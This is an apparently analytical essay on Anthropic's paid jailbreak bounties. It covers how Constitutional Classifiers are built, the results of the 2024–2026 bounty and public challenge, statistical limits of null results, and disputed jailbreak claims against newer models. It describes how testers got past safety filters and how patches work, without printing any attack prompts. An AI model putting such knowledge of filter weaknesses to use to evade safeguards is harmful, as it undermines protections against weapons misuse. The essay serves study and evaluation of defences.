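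Another researcher made a similar complaint in May 2026, though it is weaker evidence. According to Clawdbytes' *Cross model context inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the modelbugbounty@ inbox, which Anthropic set up for safety reports, sent no reply in 94 days, not even an automatic one. The researcher did receive two template answers from Anthropic, both treating the findings as feedback rather than as security vulnerabilities. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed this account, and Anthropic may have been right to classify the findings this way.

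Anthropic acted quickly on Amazon's jailbreak in June 2026, but that episode is a poor guide to how it treats an email from a stranger. Anthropic does not seem to publish how many jailbreak reports it receives by email or how long it takes to answer them, so outsiders can't tell whether the two complaints are typical.

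## Paid bounties for jailbreaks

The UK government had doubts about bug bounties for AI models because it is hard to specify in advance what counts as a model vulnerability, and it may be unclear how to fix one. A company that offers money for "unsafe behaviour" without defining it will end up arguing with claimants, and if it can't fix what they find, it will have paid only to learn about its weaknesses.

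Since August 2024, Anthropic has paid bounties mainly for universal jailbreaks in a few named fields, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers get a fixed list of forbidden questions and try to extract detailed answers to all of them with one method, so success can be judged largely by counting answers. They are attacking a filter around the model, and Anthropic can retrain that filter without changing the model.

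### How the filters work

Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of rules that separates allowed from forbidden content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company uses Claude to write large numbers of allowed and forbidden questions and answers, then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains two filters on this material, one to check what the user writes and one to check what the model writes. A set of harmless questions from a contractor helps keep the filters from blocking too much.

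Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

### The bounties of 2024

Anthropic's first bounty for model flaws was an invitation-only programme on HackerOne that paid for safety problems in released models. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced its successor in August 2024, mentions it as an existing programme, so it was running within ten months of the letter to the UK government, and perhaps before the letter. Anthropic gave no start date, rewards or results for it, and does not appear to have published them since.

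The August 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN weapons or cybersecurity. Researchers had to apply by 16 August, and those Anthropic chose could test a safeguard it had not yet released. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, a single, unrepeatable leak of credit card details would not have qualified. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks and that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. Anthropic linked the programme to its White House commitments and the G7 code but did not mention its response to Britain.

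Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. Over two months they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so it was stricter than a filter Anthropic could practically have given its customers.

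### A week open to everyone

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed every level. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, partly because the method needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two answered all eight questions without a universal method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results, though HackerOne helped run the event.

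A fixed list of questions makes a model flaw easier to define, but the borderline case shows that judgement is still needed. Marking was also difficult, because Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and Claude refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question.

The entrants had some advantages over real attackers. The automatic marking showed them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have patched them, but a real attacker would have more than seven days.

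### What a null result can show

The 2024 result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that each of the 183 testers independently has the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/183, or 1.6%. This is the 95% upper bound on p, so the result would be unlikely if p were higher. If p were 1.6%, about 160 of 10,000 similar attackers would succeed.

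Even one success could cause trouble, because other people can copy a universal jailbreak. For a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 succeeds, p would have to be about 1 in 200,000. Showing through a bounty that p is that low would take nearly 600,000 testers, all of them unsuccessful. A bounty can therefore expose a weak filter, but it has far too few testers to certify that a filter is this strong.

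In February 2025, one of 339 entrants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 testers in 2024 had had the same chance of success, there would have been a 58% chance that all of them failed. Counting all four entrants who passed every level raises the success rate to 1.2% and lowers the chance that all 183 failed to 11%. The 2024 result is therefore only weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the version broken in February.

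These calculations don't account for differences between people. The 2024 testers averaged about 16 hours each, while the February winners each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic had picked the 2024 group for their expertise, so typical attackers would probably do worse, but a few might be more skilled or more patient. The two groups also faced different questions and filters. The 339 are only the people who passed the first level, so the success rate among everyone who tried may have been lower.

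### The bounty behind ASL-3

Anthropic (2025) announced the next bounty in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons. Researchers from the 2024 programme and newly invited applicants attacked an updated, unreleased version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme ran until 18 May.

Four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out.

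The bounty was part of Anthropic's case that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard for releasing a model. The standard has seven criteria, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the bounty among the measures that meet four of them: layered defences, red teaming, monitoring, and protection when the model runs on other companies' platforms.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the bounty and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Most of them yielded much poorer information than an unprotected model would have given, and Anthropic had remedies for all of them. The public version of the report is redacted and does not separate the bounty's findings from those of the other red teaming or give the number of rewards paid.

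Anthropic can try to fix a reported jailbreak by having a language model write many variations on it, then retraining the filter to recognise them. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red teaming. Training on the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

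This is a good answer to the government's doubt about fixes when attacks resemble earlier ones. But the retrained filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of science questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic also expected that some attacks would expose fundamental weaknesses and take weeks or months to deal with. It forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That is surprisingly high, but Anthropic reasoned that brief access would be of limited use because a weapons project would need help over weeks or months.

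In the safeguards report, Anthropic gave the range of rewards as $1,500 to $26,000, slightly more than it had advertised. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, but that rate applies only to someone who succeeds. In the February challenge, nearly everyone earned nothing, and the $55,000 in rewards averaged about $15 an hour over an estimated 3,700 hours of work.

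Bounty testers also can't see whether the filters are switched on everywhere. Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report that its biological weapons filters had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What has run since

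On 22 May 2025 Anthropic moved its testers to a continuing bounty on Opus 4. It was still invitation-only, but anyone could apply. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, provided the jailbreaks drew out information about biological weapons.

Bounties on the biological weapons filters ran again from 20 April to 11 September 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub still listed bounties for its filters, and the company opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic invited security researchers in general to submit findings but did not mention a reward, so the programme may not be a bounty. The Decoder reported that the company was also setting up a team to watch its channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

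In August 2024 Anthropic said it planned to open its jailbreak bounty more widely. More than two years later, it seems to have offered the general public money for jailbreaks only once, during one week in February 2025. Paid jailbreak testing was still by invitation in May 2026, when Anthropic opened its infrastructure bounty to everyone, and the company does not appear to have announced a change since.

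Anthropic may soon need human testers less. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested an automated red-teaming system on the same eight questions as the 2026 bounties, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

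That is a strong argument for using machines to find weaknesses in a known filter. But a bounty also gives someone who already has a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling or publishing it, which automated testing does not. Anthropic recognised this incentive in 2025, when it planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more there than it was paying.

### Has anyone broken the newer filters?

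In 2026 Anthropic described a new generation of Constitutional Classifiers. The system screens every conversation with a low-compute check on the model's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which examines the question and the answer together. The system adds about 1% to running costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

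That is encouraging, but the February challenge produced only one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that rate held steady, 1,700 hours of testing would find none 63% of the time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it told ITPro that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours and that outside testing organisations had also failed to find one. At the February rate, 1,000 hours would produce none about three times in four. These totals therefore establish little, although a rate based on a single success is very rough.

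Anthropic acknowledged at launch that Britain's AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Government testers had already found several universal jailbreaks against earlier versions of the filters.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. He published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said some answers had not come from Fable 5, which hands sensitive questions to a weaker model, and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found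 no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

Pliny and Anthropic used different tests. Pliny counted it as a success if the model discussed subjects it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic required someone to defeat the separate filters and get meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that standard, and on the evidence reported, Anthropic seems to be right. But in August 2024 Anthropic had defined a jailbreak as a way around a model's built-in safety measures that produces normally restricted responses, and talking a model out of its refusals fits that definition well.

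"Universal" also has more than one meaning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses it for added text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. In its February challenge, Anthropic used it for a strategy that got detailed answers to each of eight questions about chemical weapons. A jailbreak that Anthropic counted as universal could therefore be fairly narrow by CNAS's definition.

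The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June raised the same problem. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the model's restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. But the security specialist Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that the report on the jailbreak showed "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026). The strength of a claim that "no universal jailbreak" is known depends on which questions the testers used, how detailed the answers had to be, and how long they tried.

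### British advice, and the flaws that earn nothing

In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI cautiously welcomed bounties like these. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage researchers to disclose flaws responsibly. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, that a developer needed sound basic security first, and that having a programme did not automatically make a model safer.

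The two bodies recommended a clearly defined scope, an internal review to deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. Anthropic's narrow bounties fit the first recommendation well. But the two bodies left open what incentives to offer, how public the programmes should be, and how companies could cooperate on attacks that work across several models, which was the subject of Anthropic's 2023 pledge.

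The narrow scope leaves out most of what the British government had in mind in 2023. Of the government's eight classes of flaw, the announced bounties clearly pay for only one, jailbreaking methods, and then only for the small fraction that are universal and concern a subject the bounties cover. A prompt injection attack might earn money as part of such a jailbreak, but not for taking control of somebody's AI assistant. The bounties don't pay for privacy attacks, misalignment, poisoned training data, bias or poor performance. They also don't pay for finding misuse that Anthropic hasn't tried to block, since there is no filter to get past. The infrastructure bounty may pay for some related software flaws, such as a bug that exposes users' conversations, and the little-known bounty from before August 2024 may have been broader.

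There are good reasons to leave some of these out. It is hard to write a list of questions that settles whether a model is misaligned, and a bounty for wrong answers could attract endless reports of them. Still, a wider programme is possible. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that accepts reports of meaningful abuse and safety risks across its products, even when they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.
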